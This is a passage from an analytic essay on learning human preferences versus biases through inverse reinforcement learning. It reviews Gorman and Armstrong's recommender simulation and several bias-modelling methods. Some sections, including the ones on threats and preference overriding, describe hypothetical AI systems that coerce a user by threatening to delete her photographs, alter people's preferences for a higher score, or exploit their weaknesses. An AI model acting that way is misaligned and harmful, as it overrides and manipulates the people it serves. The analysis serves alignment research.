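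Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the gap exists for more ordinary planners too, even for a perfectly rational one. A planner that makes mistakes at random reveals more about R, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much the person cares about avoiding it. But even an observer who knows exactly how reliable such a planner is can determine R only up to two kinds of change, according to a theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). One is the adjustment described earlier, in which the person gains an amount of reward on entering a state and loses it on leaving. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With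 Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) contains a similar theorem for people with a known bias in how they weigh the future.

Whether an AI needs the right reward function depends on what the AI is for. Skalse and Abate observe that a system built to imitate someone can work well with the wrong reward function, while a system built to understand that person's motives needs the right one.

Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge the gap in a footnote, saying that they exclude only preferences that would never affect action in any conceivable circumstance. This excludes less than it may seem to. If the smoker would say "I want to quit" when asked, his wish affects what he does, and a full policy would include that answer. Skalse and Abate also cite work showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. The assumption is therefore mild in principle, but in practice an AI has only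 a sample of anyone's policy, and that sample may lack the situations that would distinguish two reward functions.

The fourth row, which is our addition, makes Gorman and Armstrong's recommendation harder to follow. Suppose an app knows that Ana would rather sleep and also records what she watches. Wherever the record departs from her preferences, the app has found one of her weaknesses. It learns only part of her planner this way, but that part is the one that matters day to day. A system that knows R well and observes people will therefore learn much of p even if nobody teaches it any psychology.

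### Preferences labelled as preferences

In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) adds the condition that the preferences an AI learns should be "labelled as preferences". Learning them this way is better, at every level of AI power and alignment, than learning biases labelled as biases. Without the labels, a system that learns from what people do may record a weakness as a preference and then optimise for it. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that people really like the products.

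An assistant could also make the opposite mistake. If it recorded Lena's pleasure in the word "sweet" as a bias like Tom's, it would take the word off her wrapper and spoil her enjoyment of the chocolate.

So for an AI meant to serve people, the label determines what it does with a fact. We doubt that the label matters as much for a constrained AI. A shop system that maximises sales would print "sweet" on both wrappers, whatever its database called the effect. The label would mainly help the system's makers decide which facts to leave out.

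In machine learning, an unsupervised system learns from raw data alone, while a semi-supervised system also has labels on some of the data to guide its interpretation of the rest. Gorman and Armstrong say that learning human values has to be at least semi-supervised, with normative assumptions as the labelled data. Some of these assumptions seem too obvious to state, such as the assumption that a man who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others settle conflicts between a person's preferences, for instance by ranking moral values above tastes, or determine how far to idealise her, perhaps by discounting prejudices she is unaware of and would rather not have. Still others extend her preferences to situations she has never considered. Programmers can't write all these assumptions down in advance, so a system in development will always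 lack some labels.

### Threats

Gorman and Armstrong do not consider threats in their argument. We think the possibility of threats is the most serious objection to it, because an AI that knows what someone values can threaten to take it away.

Suppose an AI that stores Maya's files knows that she values her family photographs at 500 and the privacy of her email at 100, and that reading the email would help it reach its goal. It could offer her something she values at more than 100, or it could threaten to delete the photographs. If Maya believes the threat, the rational choice is to give up her privacy to keep the photographs. The AI doesn't need to know of any weakness in her planner, and a threat may work more reliably on someone who compares losses correctly. An AI that knew only p would be worse at making such threats, because it would not know which losses matter most to her.

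The objection doesn't undermine Gorman and Armstrong's standard example, because a recommender that can only choose videos has little power to carry out a threat. But they also count an AI as constrained if it is one agent among many in an economy, as companies are. Companies that know what their customers want mostly use that knowledge to trade with them, partly because blackmail and extortion are crimes. It is safe for such an AI to know R only if something similar prevents it from making threats.

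### Influence and harm

We also object that the full ranking combines two different measures, how much influence a kind of knowledge gives an AI and how much harm each use of that influence does. Gorman and Armstrong worry about π because of the power it gives, and about p because exploitation gives people nothing in return. Their simulation avoids this problem when it compares R with p, because knowing either gives the recommender the same influence. But their argument about trade does not show why π should come between R and p.

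Suppose an AI that knows π changes what 100 people do each day, and does them an average of 1 unit of harm each because some of these changes come from fair trades. An AI that knows only p can only use tricks. It influences 30 people a day and does each of them 3 units of harm. The first AI does 100 units of harm a day and the second does 90. If each trick did 4 units of harm, the second would do 120. These numbers are invented, but which AI is safer depends on the real ones, so nobody can settle the question by argument alone.

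Every weakness in p also shows up somewhere in π. An app that knows Ana's policy knows that she keeps watching after an automatic start. It may have no information that this is a mistake, but it doesn't need that information to maximise minutes watched. For an app with this goal, knowing π is at least as useful as knowing p, and usually more useful.

The best reason we can find for ranking p as worse is that knowledge of it stays useful for longer. Ana's policy depends on what she wants now, so a record of it goes out of date when her wishes change. Her tendency to give in to automatic starts doesn't change with her wishes, so an AI that knows about it can keep using it, perhaps also on other people with the same weakness.

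The ranking of R against p is better supported than the ranking of π. If people judge offers reasonably well and threats are impossible, an AI that has to trade with them cannot leave them worse off, whereas an AI that exploits them can.

### Why a helpful AI needs to know about mistakes

Ana's assistant knows that she wants to be asleep by eleven. At five to eleven she says, "Play the next one." She may be giving in again, or she may have tomorrow off and want to stay up. To tell which, the assistant needs to know something about when she tends to give in, for example that she rarely asks for another episode unless one has just started by itself. It needs the same knowledge to warn her at half past ten, before she is tempted. Gorman and Armstrong do not weigh this drawback of keeping an AI ignorant of p.

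An AI that doesn't know p may also get R wrong, as in the chocolate auction. Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute and Andreas Stuhlmüller of the non-profit Ought studied this problem. The Future of Life Institute warned that a system that infers the wrong goals could start to behave harmfully.

Some researchers want AI systems to know much more about human error. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) proposes that systems should model people's biases to work with them better. Psychologists have identified about 200 biases, and the paper selects 20 that seem relevant to AI. A system could notice when someone is choosing an immediate reward over a larger later one and help her resist, or point out alternatives when she is about to accept a default. One suggestion would suit Ana well. People judge an experience largely by its best moment and its end, so a platform could use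 this to leave its users more satisfied after less time.

The proposal is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own. Its research questions also show that the same knowledge of biases can be used to help people or to manipulate them. Gulati and colleagues ask whether AI could learn to spot decoys, which are inferior options added to make another option look better, and whether it could learn to place them effectively. They also ask whether the halo effect, in which one good quality colours people's view of everything else, could make systems easier to trust, and acknowledge that people might then trust a chatbot regardless of how well it performs. They want to move "from manipulation to collaboration", and note that casinos, addictive apps and election campaigns already use biases to manipulate people.

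Even an AI that uses the knowledge only for a person's benefit may go too far. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong define overriding someone's preferences as putting her in a situation where what she does serves those preferences badly. Their examples range from manipulative advertising to drugs and coercive brain surgery. They then show that an AI serving an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take control of her. Ana loses some sleep when she acts on her own. The AI would score higher if it could alter her so that she always did what was best by her own reward function, because she would then lose none. They note that their formalism cannot represent self-determination or mental integrity. We add that people generally want to run their own lives, so a reward function that left this out would be an incomplete account of what they want.

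A rational person is not safe from overriding either if the AI is slightly unsure what counts as her preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a 99% probability to the view that only Ana's present wishes count. It gives the remaining 1% to the view that, if it altered her, her new wishes would count instead. Leaving her alone scores 10. The AI could also make her want something extremely easy to provide, which would score 200 by the new wishes and 9 by the old ones. The expected score of altering her is

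0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91

which is more than 10, so the AI would alter her. A powerful system can therefore know someone's preferences almost perfectly and still do her great harm because of the small part it has wrong.

### How much should an AI know before deployment?

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions. Side effects support this conclusion, as does the argument about timing. A powerful AI can't act without affecting the world, and no physical measure is enough to identify the effects that matter. For example, an action that slightly shifted the planets' orbits over a billion years would move far more mass than one that killed every human being. An AI has to know what people care about to recognise that killing everyone is incomparably worse. Even when it makes a cup of tea, it has to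 judge what it may use up or disturb.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers it impossible to include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function. He instead wants machines to aim at satisfying human preferences and to keep learning what these are. On this view, an AI will always have an incomplete account of R and should be built to act safely despite this.

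A good personal assistant doesn't know most of her employer's preferences, but she can recognise when a decision isn't hers to make, explain the options truthfully and ask. An AI that did the same would need to know roughly what people find unacceptable, which is much less than it would need to know to settle every trade-off for them.

The weak point of this approach is that the AI can choose Ana's answer if the answer depends on the order of the questions and the AI can predict how. The child chose its career in the same way by asking its mother. The AI could ask Ana how she would like to be asked, and if her answer to that also depended on the wording, it could choose the wording at random. But these remedies work only if the AI already aims to ask fairly, so its makers have to get at least that preference right in advance.

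*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a reason to think both sides overestimate the work involved. It argues that human values have a rational structure, which allows an AI to infer many of them from a few. People want most things for the sake of something else. For example, we can predict that people would want to avoid a kind of catastrophe no one has ever expressed a view on, because it would destroy what they care about more fundamentally. If this is right, an AI can know most preferences without learning each one separately, and an AI that asks as it goes would need to ask fewer questions.

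We think the inference has two limits. It can show what people want as a means, but knowledge of their basic ends has to come from another source. It also works less well on choices that don't serve the person's ends. An AI that took Ana's late viewing as a clue to her other values would infer the wrong ones.

We think Gorman and Armstrong's requirement is too strong for an AI whose actions people can reverse. If the AI misjudges a preference, people can correct it, and it can ask next time. The requirement is more convincing for actions that are irreversible or too fast for the AI to consult anyone, because it then has to rely on what it already knows.

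## What does the video recommender simulation show?

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate their ranking by simulating a constrained AI, a recommender that offers the same user one video a day. Its only goal is for her to watch each video to the end. They note that this goal suits neither the user, who values her time and enjoyment, nor the company, which would care more about keeping subscribers or showing advertisements. They compare recommenders that start with different knowledge of the user.

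### The model

Each day the simulation generates 1,000 random videos, each described by ten numbers between 0 and 1. Five measure features that matter to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five measure tricks that work on their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Ten matching numbers measure how much the user enjoys each preference feature and how susceptible she is to each trick.

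ΔR is the distance between the user's preference numbers and the video's, so ΔR² is the sum of the five squared differences. Δp is the same distance for the tricks. The chance that she watches the whole video is

exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

This is 1 if the video matches her on all ten numbers, and it falls as the differences grow. If she watches, the video's value to her is

10 − 100ΔR²

Doing something else instead of watching counts as 0, so watching is worth her time only if ΔR² is below 0.1. We estimate that about 10 of the day's 1,000 videos meet this condition for an average user.

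Suppose Ana's app has to choose between two videos.

| | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance that Ana finishes it | Value to Ana if she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.08 | 0.16 | 79% | +2 |
| Thriller full of cliffhangers | 0.20 | 0.01 | 81% | −10 |

The recommender offers Ana the thriller because she is slightly more likely to finish it, regardless of its value to her.

A recommender that starts without some of the user's numbers generates 1,000 random possible users and weights each one by how well their numbers fit what the real user has watched and rejected so far. With only two possible users, for example, one might have had an 80% chance of watching yesterday's video and the other a 20% chance. If the real user watched it, the two get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If their chances of watching a new video are 30% and 90%, the recommender's estimate for that video is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 =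 0.42. It estimates this chance for all 1,000 videos and offers the one with the highest estimate. This strategy is greedy, because the recommender never offers a less promising video just to learn more about the user.

### The results

Gorman and Armstrong ran five recommenders and averaged the results over 150 users. Four are designed to get the user to watch videos in full. Of these, one is given no information about the user, one is given only her preferences, one only her irrationalities, and one both. The fifth, the aligned recommender, is given her preferences and always offers the video that fits them best, whether or not she is likely to watch it.

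The paper's text gives numbers for some of these systems but only the order of the others. We estimated the missing starting values from the formulas.

| What the recommender knows at the start | Full watches | Value to the user per video offered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Below 40% (our estimate: 38%) | About −13.5 (our estimate) |
| Preferences only | About 55% (our estimate) | About 0 (our estimate) |
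| Irrationalities only | About 55% (our estimate) | About −20 (our estimate) |
| Both | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Preferences, and serves them (aligned) | About 46% | About +3 |

The estimates match the order that Gorman and Armstrong describe. Of the four systems that pursue full watches, the one that knows only preferences does the least harm at the start, the one that knows only irrationalities does the most, and the one that knows neither falls in between. As the three systems with incomplete knowledge learn, they come to behave like the one that knows both.

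### Checking the figures

The paper has had little outside scrutiny. It carries a notice of submission to the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals, but the csauthors.net bibliography *Rebecca Gormann* (sic), which has entries up to August 2025, lists it only as a 2022 preprint. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, cites it for the warning that machines may mistake human irrationalities for values and optimise for them. The survey does not use the simulation, and nobody appears to have published a replication or extension of it. However, the formulas are simple enough to check the main figures by hand, and the arithmetic that follows is ours.

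The aligned recommender ignores the tricks, so how well they match the user is random. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of exp(−difference²) is 0.8615. With five tricks, the expected factor is 0.8615⁵, or about 0.475. The recommender also can't match the user's preferences perfectly. We estimate that the best of 1,000 random videos has a ΔR² of about 0.033, which multiplies the chance by another 0.967. The product, 0.475 × 0.967, is about 0.46, which matches the reported 46%.

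A video with a ΔR² of 0.033 is worth 10 − 3.3 = 6.7 to a user who watches it. She watches 46% of the videos offered, so the average over all of them, counting rejected videos as 0, is about 3.1. This is close to the reported +3, so the reported values are averages of this kind.

For the recommender that knows both, a 77% chance of watching means that ΔR² and Δp² add up to about 0.26, because exp(−0.26) = 0.77. The recommender has no reason to favour either, so we can split the sum evenly. With a ΔR² of 0.13, a watched video is worth about −3 to the user, or about −2.4 per video offered, which again matches the reported figure.

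On its first day, the ignorant recommender does best by offering a video close to the middle on every feature. A video exactly in the middle would have an average factor of 0.9226 for each of the ten features, which gives a chance of 0.9226¹⁰, or about 45%. The best of the day's 1,000 videos is a little off the middle, which lowers the chance to about 38%, consistent with Gorman and Armstrong's figure of "less than 40%".

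The published numbers therefore follow from the published formulas. Whether the formulas describe people is a separate matter.

### What the assumptions decide

Knowledge of preferences and knowledge of irrationalities produce the same number of full watches because ΔR² and Δp² enter the chance of watching in exactly the same way, as Gorman and Armstrong note. They also conclude that knowing too much about irrationalities increases an algorithm's effective power, but in their model knowing preferences increases it by exactly as much.

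The difference in harm comes from the other formula, in which only ΔR² affects the user's value. A recommender that matches her preferences therefore helps her, while one that matches her weaknesses does nothing for her. If we swapped the labels on the five tricks and the five preferences, every recommender would still choose the same videos, but the harmful recommender would become the harmless one, and vice versa. The simulation assumes that satisfying a preference has value and exploiting a weakness has none, and calculates how much that matters for one kind of recommender. It therefore can't test whether irrationalities are more dangerous to know than preferences.

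One of the less obvious results is that an ignorant recommender is not safe in this model. Here are the four starting values again, arranged by what the recommender knows.

| | Doesn't know irrationalities | Knows irrationalities |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know preferences | −13.5 | −20 |
| Knows preferences | 0 | −2.4 |

Knowing the user's weaknesses makes the outcome worse for her in both rows, consistent with the ranking. But knowing her preferences reduces the harm by much more, so in this model a recommender that knows both harms her less than one that knows neither.

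The recommender that knows only the user's weaknesses does more damage than the ignorant one because it gets her to finish about 55% of the videos instead of 38%. The videos she watches are almost equally bad for her in both cases. We estimate that each one harms her by about 36 under the ignorant recommender and about 37 under the other.

The simulation doesn't directly compare knowledge of the user's policy with knowledge of her preferences or irrationalities, because every system that knows her policy also knows its parts. But we can work out what a system that knew only her policy would do. A greedy recommender needs only the chance that she will watch each video, which her policy supplies. It would therefore choose the same videos as the recommender that knows both her preferences and her irrationalities, at a value of −2.4. That puts policy between preferences at 0 and irrationalities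 at −20, which is where Gorman and Armstrong rank it for a constrained AI. They do not make this argument, and it leaves out their worry about an AI removing its constraints, because a recommender in this model can only choose videos.

The benefit of teaching the recommender only preferences is temporary. As it observes what the user watches, it learns her weaknesses too, and its value to her falls from about 0 towards −2.4. The recommender that started out knowing her weaknesses rises from −20 towards the same value. The kind of knowledge a system starts with therefore matters only while it is still learning. Learning is slow in the model, because each day shows only whether she finished one video. The aligned recommender never declines in this way, because it has a different goal.

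### Where the model departs from people

The 10 in the value formula is an assumption about how much better a perfect video is than whatever else the user might do. Gorman and Armstrong justify counting the alternative as 0 by saying that adding a constant to a reward function changes nothing, but that is true only if one adds it to every option, including the alternative. Suppose the user is ill in bed with little else to do, and a perfect video is worth 40 more than the alternative. The recommender that knows both would then give her about (40 − 13) × 0.77 = 21 per video offered, and the aligned one about (40 − 3.3) × 0.46 = 17. The recommender that exploits her weaknesses would serve her better, because it gets her to watch more videos, which are now worth her time.

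So the finding that every unaligned recommender leaves users worse off depends on the chosen constant. The gap of 20 between the recommender that knows only preferences and the one that knows only irrationalities doesn't depend on it, because users finish the same number of videos with both.

The example also shows that the aligned recommender isn't the best one for the user. It offers the video she would most enjoy even if she will probably reject it. A recommender that maximized expected value would sometimes offer a slightly worse match that she was much more likely to watch, but it would have to know her weaknesses to do so.

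The model also treats susceptibility to a trick rather like a taste for it. A user with a susceptibility of 0.2 to cliffhangers is more likely to finish a video that scores 0.2 for cliffhangers than one that scores 0.9, as if the extra cliffhangers put her off. But we expect most tricks to have more effect the more a video uses them, at least up to a point. If so, a recommender could do well by choosing videos full of tricks without knowing anything about the user, and keeping it ignorant of her irrationalities would protect her less than the model suggests.

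The user is also irrational in a way that the five tricks don't capture. She has a 74% chance of watching a video whose tricks match her exactly but whose ΔR² is 0.3, even though it is worth −20 to her. A perfectly rational user would refuse every video with a ΔR² above 0.1, so this readiness to watch poor videos is irrational by Gorman and Armstrong's definition. The formula for the chance of watching is built into every recommender in the simulation, so even the one that "knows only preferences" starts with a good deal of information about the user's irrationality.

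Two further simplifications make the harm look smaller than it might be. The model counts only lost time as a harm of exploitation, though Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that people may also suffer from knowing or suspecting that a system is exploiting them. The user's ten numbers also never change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton et al., 2022), which Gorman and Armstrong co-wrote, points out that systems which change people's behaviour also change their preferences, and calls for a science of how this happens. It distinguishes permissible changes of preference from manipulation, a distinction the simulation cannot represent. If a recommender could gradually move Ana's tastes towards whatever it had to offer, ΔR² would shrink, and the value formula would count the result as a benefit to her.

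### Grounded knowledge

A recommender may also hold information about people that it can't yet use. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete that nobody can read. A short text in both Linear A and English would make the whole encyclopaedia readable. This key can be short because the encyclopaedia already describes the world the reader lives in. If the signs were random, a key that turned them into true statements would have to contain nearly all the facts.

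The short text grounds the encyclopaedia by connecting its signs to things in the world. As an example of data without this connection, Gorman and Armstrong describe a person who searches the web to ask whether they should worry that their nose is still dripping after last night's fight. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of influenza from searches, might have counted this search as evidence of flu, because it matched words regardless of what they meant.

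The recommenders in the simulation have a timeline of each video's features and a record of when the user stopped watching, but they use only the average features and whether she finished. A person with the same data might guess that she stopped at the part she liked least, and look at what was on the screen then.

To model a system that makes such inferences, Gorman and Armstrong changed one rule so that the grounded recommender receives one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, whenever she rejects a video. It may receive a number it already has. At first it performs as badly as the ignorant recommender, but it soon overtakes the one that knows only preferences and the one that knows only irrationalities, and approaches the one that knows both. By our calculation, it needs on average between six and seven rejections to collect five of the numbers and about 29 to collect all ten.

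The speed of this learning is also an assumption. The simulation gives the grounded recommender correct values instead of having it infer them from the timelines. The result shows how much such inferences would help a recommender that could make them, but not how hard they are to make.

Gorman and Armstrong worry most about what they call an overhang of cached information. An ignorant recommender may store its records for months without being able to interpret them. If it then found the key, it could use it on every stored record. With 30 rejections on record, it would learn an average of 9.6 of the user's ten numbers at once, and its performance would jump to almost the level of the system that knows both. Its makers could not have seen this coming from its earlier performance. The paper refers to *Practical symbol grounding*, another paper by the same authors, for the general claim that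 grounding can cause sudden jumps in power. That paper was then in preparation, and the csauthors.net bibliography does not list it.

In 2020 Armstrong thought that the symbols of language models such as GPT-3 were almost certainly ungrounded. A present-day language model would have no trouble with the question about the nose. A company that builds a recommender on such a model may therefore supply much of the key on the first day, which would make the records it already holds useful immediately.

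In the simulation, the jump would not harm the user, because the ignorant recommender is worse for her than the one that knows both. The jump would raise the value of its videos towards −2.4. No recommender in the model can get more than about 77% of its videos watched in full, however much information it has. Gorman and Armstrong accept that the effect might be fairly trivial for a video recommender, but they expect far greater effects from the systems that select search results, news and social media posts.

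## How do learning methods allow for human error?

Every recommender in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation started with the formula that turned the user's tastes and weaknesses into her choices. A system that learns about real people has no such formula. Behaviour alone can't show how to divide a policy into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, so the system's designers have to assume something about the planner. The strictest common model has one free parameter, and the loosest is a neural network that learns the planner from data.

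### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model treats every mistake as noise. It supposes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and a parameter β sets how reliably they do so. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, trace the model to work by Duncan Luce in 1959 and write it as

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · R(s, a))

The probability of an action a in a situation s is exp(β · R) for a, divided by the sum of exp(β · R) over all actions available in s.

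Suppose someone chooses between two options with rewards of 2 and 1, and picks each with probability proportional to e^(β × reward). At β = 0 she chooses at random. At β = 1 she picks the better option with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, and at β = 5 she picks it 99.3% of the time. Rewards of 10 and 5 at β = 1 also give 99.3%, because only the product of β and the reward matters. An AI therefore can't tell from her choices whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

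The model works well where errors are close to random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, reports that Ziebart and colleagues used a model of this type to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had kept back for testing. The survey also describes what may be the largest practical use of IRL, in which Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%.

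Suppose the app starts an episode on 30 evenings and Ana manages to switch it off on 3 of them. With β = 1, the best estimate of how much more she values watching than sleep is ln(27/3) = 2.2. After 300 evenings with the same proportions, the estimate is still 2.2, but its 95% range has narrowed from 1.0–3.4 to 1.8–2.6. Assuming that Ana is less reliable only raises the estimate. At β = 0.1 it is 22, because someone who hardly follows her preferences would need a very strong one to watch so regularly.

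The Boltzmann model adds the normative assumption that, for any positive β, the option a person takes more often is the one she wants more. The system estimates R but learns very little about p, just one number that covers mistakes of every kind. It records Ana's weakness for automatic starts as a taste for late episodes, which it includes in R.

### Named biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, kept the Boltzmann formula for random errors and added two systematic ones. People may have false beliefs, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, which means that they multiply the value of anything d steps away by

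1 / (1 + kd)

where k is the strength of the bias. This produces reversals like Ana's between noon and eleven.

One of their examples is a walk to lunch, and we have added numbers to it. A doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 14, and her k is 1. The nearest doughnut shop is three minutes away. The café is six minutes away in another direction, and the route passes a second branch of the doughnut shop after four minutes.

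When Alice sets out, a doughnut from the nearest shop counts for 6 / (1 + 3) = 1.5 and the café for 14 / (1 + 6) = 2, so she heads for the café. Four minutes later she is at the door of the second branch. A doughnut now counts for its full 6, while the café, two minutes further on, counts for 14 / (1 + 2) = 4.7, so she goes in and eats a doughnut.

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has the same preferences and k but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own behaviour correctly. She knows that she would stop for a doughnut on the short route, so she takes a seven-minute route that avoids the shop. The café by this route counts for 14 / (1 + 7) = 1.75, which is still better than 1.5.

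An observer can work out Alice's preferences from her choices. Suppose they know that the doughnut is worth 6, that k is 1 and that Alice is naive and makes no random errors. Because she set out for the café, its value divided by 7 must be more than 1.5, so it is worth more than 10.5. Because she gave in at the door, its value divided by 3 must be less than 6, so it is worth less than 18. She therefore values the café between 1.75 and 3 times as much as a doughnut, even though she ended up at the doughnut shop.

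In practice, the observer knows none of this in advance, so Evans and colleagues define a large set of possible people. Each has particular values, beliefs, random error and k, and is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. Their program first treats all these people as equally likely, then weights each one by how probable the observed walk would be for that person. Several explanations usually remain plausible. Alice may not have known that the nearest doughnut shop was open, or she may prefer the doughnuts at the second branch.

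In one test, the program was given three walks in which the same walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. It put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the three walks to 50 people, 54% (±7 percentage points) thought she preferred the café.

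We find this result encouraging but weak. The 59% figure is close to an even split, which falls within the margin of error. The walker was also a drawing on a grid with no real preferences to infer, so the test measures agreement with human intuition. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement. The comparison was more convincing when people explained a single walk in their own words. For both Alice's route and Beth's, the program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible explanations, and both ranked temptation below tastes and false beliefs.

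The normative assumption here is that the undiscounted numbers reflect what Alice wants and the discounting is a mistake. Someone could instead hold that pleasure now is worth more to her than pleasure later, and that she made no mistake. If the assumption is right, the system gets a better R than a Boltzmann learner would. But it also represents p explicitly, as a list of biases with a strength for each.

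Such a list is easy to use. With the numbers above, a doughnut stall two minutes before the café tempts Alice once she is less than half a minute from it, because at half a minute both options count for 4. A navigation app could use this threshold to keep her away from doughnuts, and a doughnut company could use it to decide where to put its stalls.

### People who plan only so far

The Boltzmann formula has another limitation, which Jacob and colleagues illustrate with a maze. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to the orange star when the path to it is easy to find. When that path is equally long but harder to find, the agent goes to the blue star. The formula can't account for this change because it includes the value of each action but not the effort of working that value out.

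*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models a person who searches for a plan until she has examined a certain number of situations, acts on the unfinished plan, and then plans again from where she ends up. That number varies at random from one search to the next, but it is usually moderate because very long plans take a lot of effort to make and very short ones are of little use.

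This allows an observer to learn what an agent wants even when the agent fails. In one example, an agent in a game of locked doors wants a blue gem. It uses its only key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. Earlier methods for recognising plans often assume that people can always reach their goals, so they handle such cases badly. Children can infer goals from failed attempts by 18 months, when they will help an adult they have seen try something and fail.

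The observer's program keeps many hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move and drops the worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blue gem and a red one are equally likely goals, and the agent walks past the door to the red gem. If it would do this 80% of the time when it wants blue and 10% of the time when it wants red, the probability of blue rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%. The program extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole game for every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the program inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian form of IRL, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

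People also differ in how far ahead they plan. Jacob and colleagues estimate this planning budget for each person, or group of people, at the same time as the rewards. Their method requires a planning algorithm that can stop at any point and still give an answer. Planning 20 steps ahead with such an algorithm also produces the answers for every smaller number of steps, so testing every budget up to 20 takes no longer than testing 20 alone.

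Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on five simulated agents, which looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method inferred these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted only 20%, less than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the four directions. However, the researchers had generated the agents from the model they were testing, so the test took place under ideal conditions.

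Two further tests used records of human behaviour. In the first, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. She may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple, and her budget is the number of rounds of reasoning she does about what the listener will think. The second used chess games between people. On these tasks the method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the budgets it inferred correlated with the players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

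These methods add the normative assumption that a person wants what her search was aiming at, and that she falls short only because she stops searching too soon. On this view, a chess player who loses her queen wanted to keep it. The system learns R and part of p, namely how far ahead each person looks. A helper could use this to give a hint at the point where someone's planning stops, and an opponent could use it to set a trap one move beyond that point.

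### What a driver overlooks

People also make mistakes because they can't attend to everything. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who keeps only some of the objects around her in mind and plans perfectly as if the others did not exist. The probability that she has a particular set of objects C in mind is proportional to

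exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

Here V(C) is how well she would actually do if she planned with only the objects in C, and |C| is the number of those objects, which stands for mental effort. H(C) is her bias, which adds a weight λ for each object of a given type. A negative λ means she tends to overlook that type. For example, a driver from southern California may have a negative λ for ice.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver had a weight for each type of object, drawn at random between −50 and 50. The program tried to recover these weights from 125 drives per driver. It did well for ice and cones but much less well for parked cars, where a bias could do the most damage.

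An observer can infer the driver's bias from her driving because the bias affects which obstacles she notices. On the grid, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. Suppose a cone stands in her path. Noticing it saves her 10 points but takes effort worth 1, and her bias for cones, λ, is added to the result. If λ is −20, the total is 10 − 1 − 20 = −11, so she overlooks the cone and hits it. If λ is 20, the total is 29, so she notices the cone and steers round it.

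If a parked car is in her path, noticing it can mean earning 100 instead of losing 100, a difference of 200. The total is 149 if her λ is −50 and 249 if it is 50, so she is practically certain to notice the car in either case. Drivers with these two values behave alike, so no amount of data from such scenes would distinguish them.

The finding therefore depends on the range of weights. By the same arithmetic, a driver with a λ of −300 would run into parked cars, so her bias would be obvious. Biases stay hidden when they make an accident more likely but are too weak to cause it. This makes it harder to exploit people's most serious weaknesses, but also harder to warn people about them.

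Banerjee and colleagues also tested standard IRL on such a driver, simulating one who tends to overlook ice. They let the method explain her 100 drives with a reward for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount rate. It modelled her failure to notice ice partly as a liking for it, and even the best fit was poor. The imitation was noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also visited mainly one of two ice patches that she crossed about equally often.

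A larger test used ten real traffic scenes from recordings published by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the driver was a trained AI. Banerjee and colleagues had given it biases, and it followed their model exactly. Twelve minutes of driving were enough to recover its three weights, which here concerned how other vehicles moved in relation to its own. Twelve minutes is probably far too optimistic for people, who wouldn't follow the model exactly and whose attention would shift during a drive, which the model doesn't allow.

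The normative assumption is unusually strong, because the researchers supply the whole reward function, R. They know that drivers want to arrive without hitting anything, and they count any remaining departure from good driving as bias or noise. The method therefore reverses IRL by taking R as given and inferring p, the kind of knowledge that Gorman and Armstrong consider most dangerous. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring R and p together as future work.

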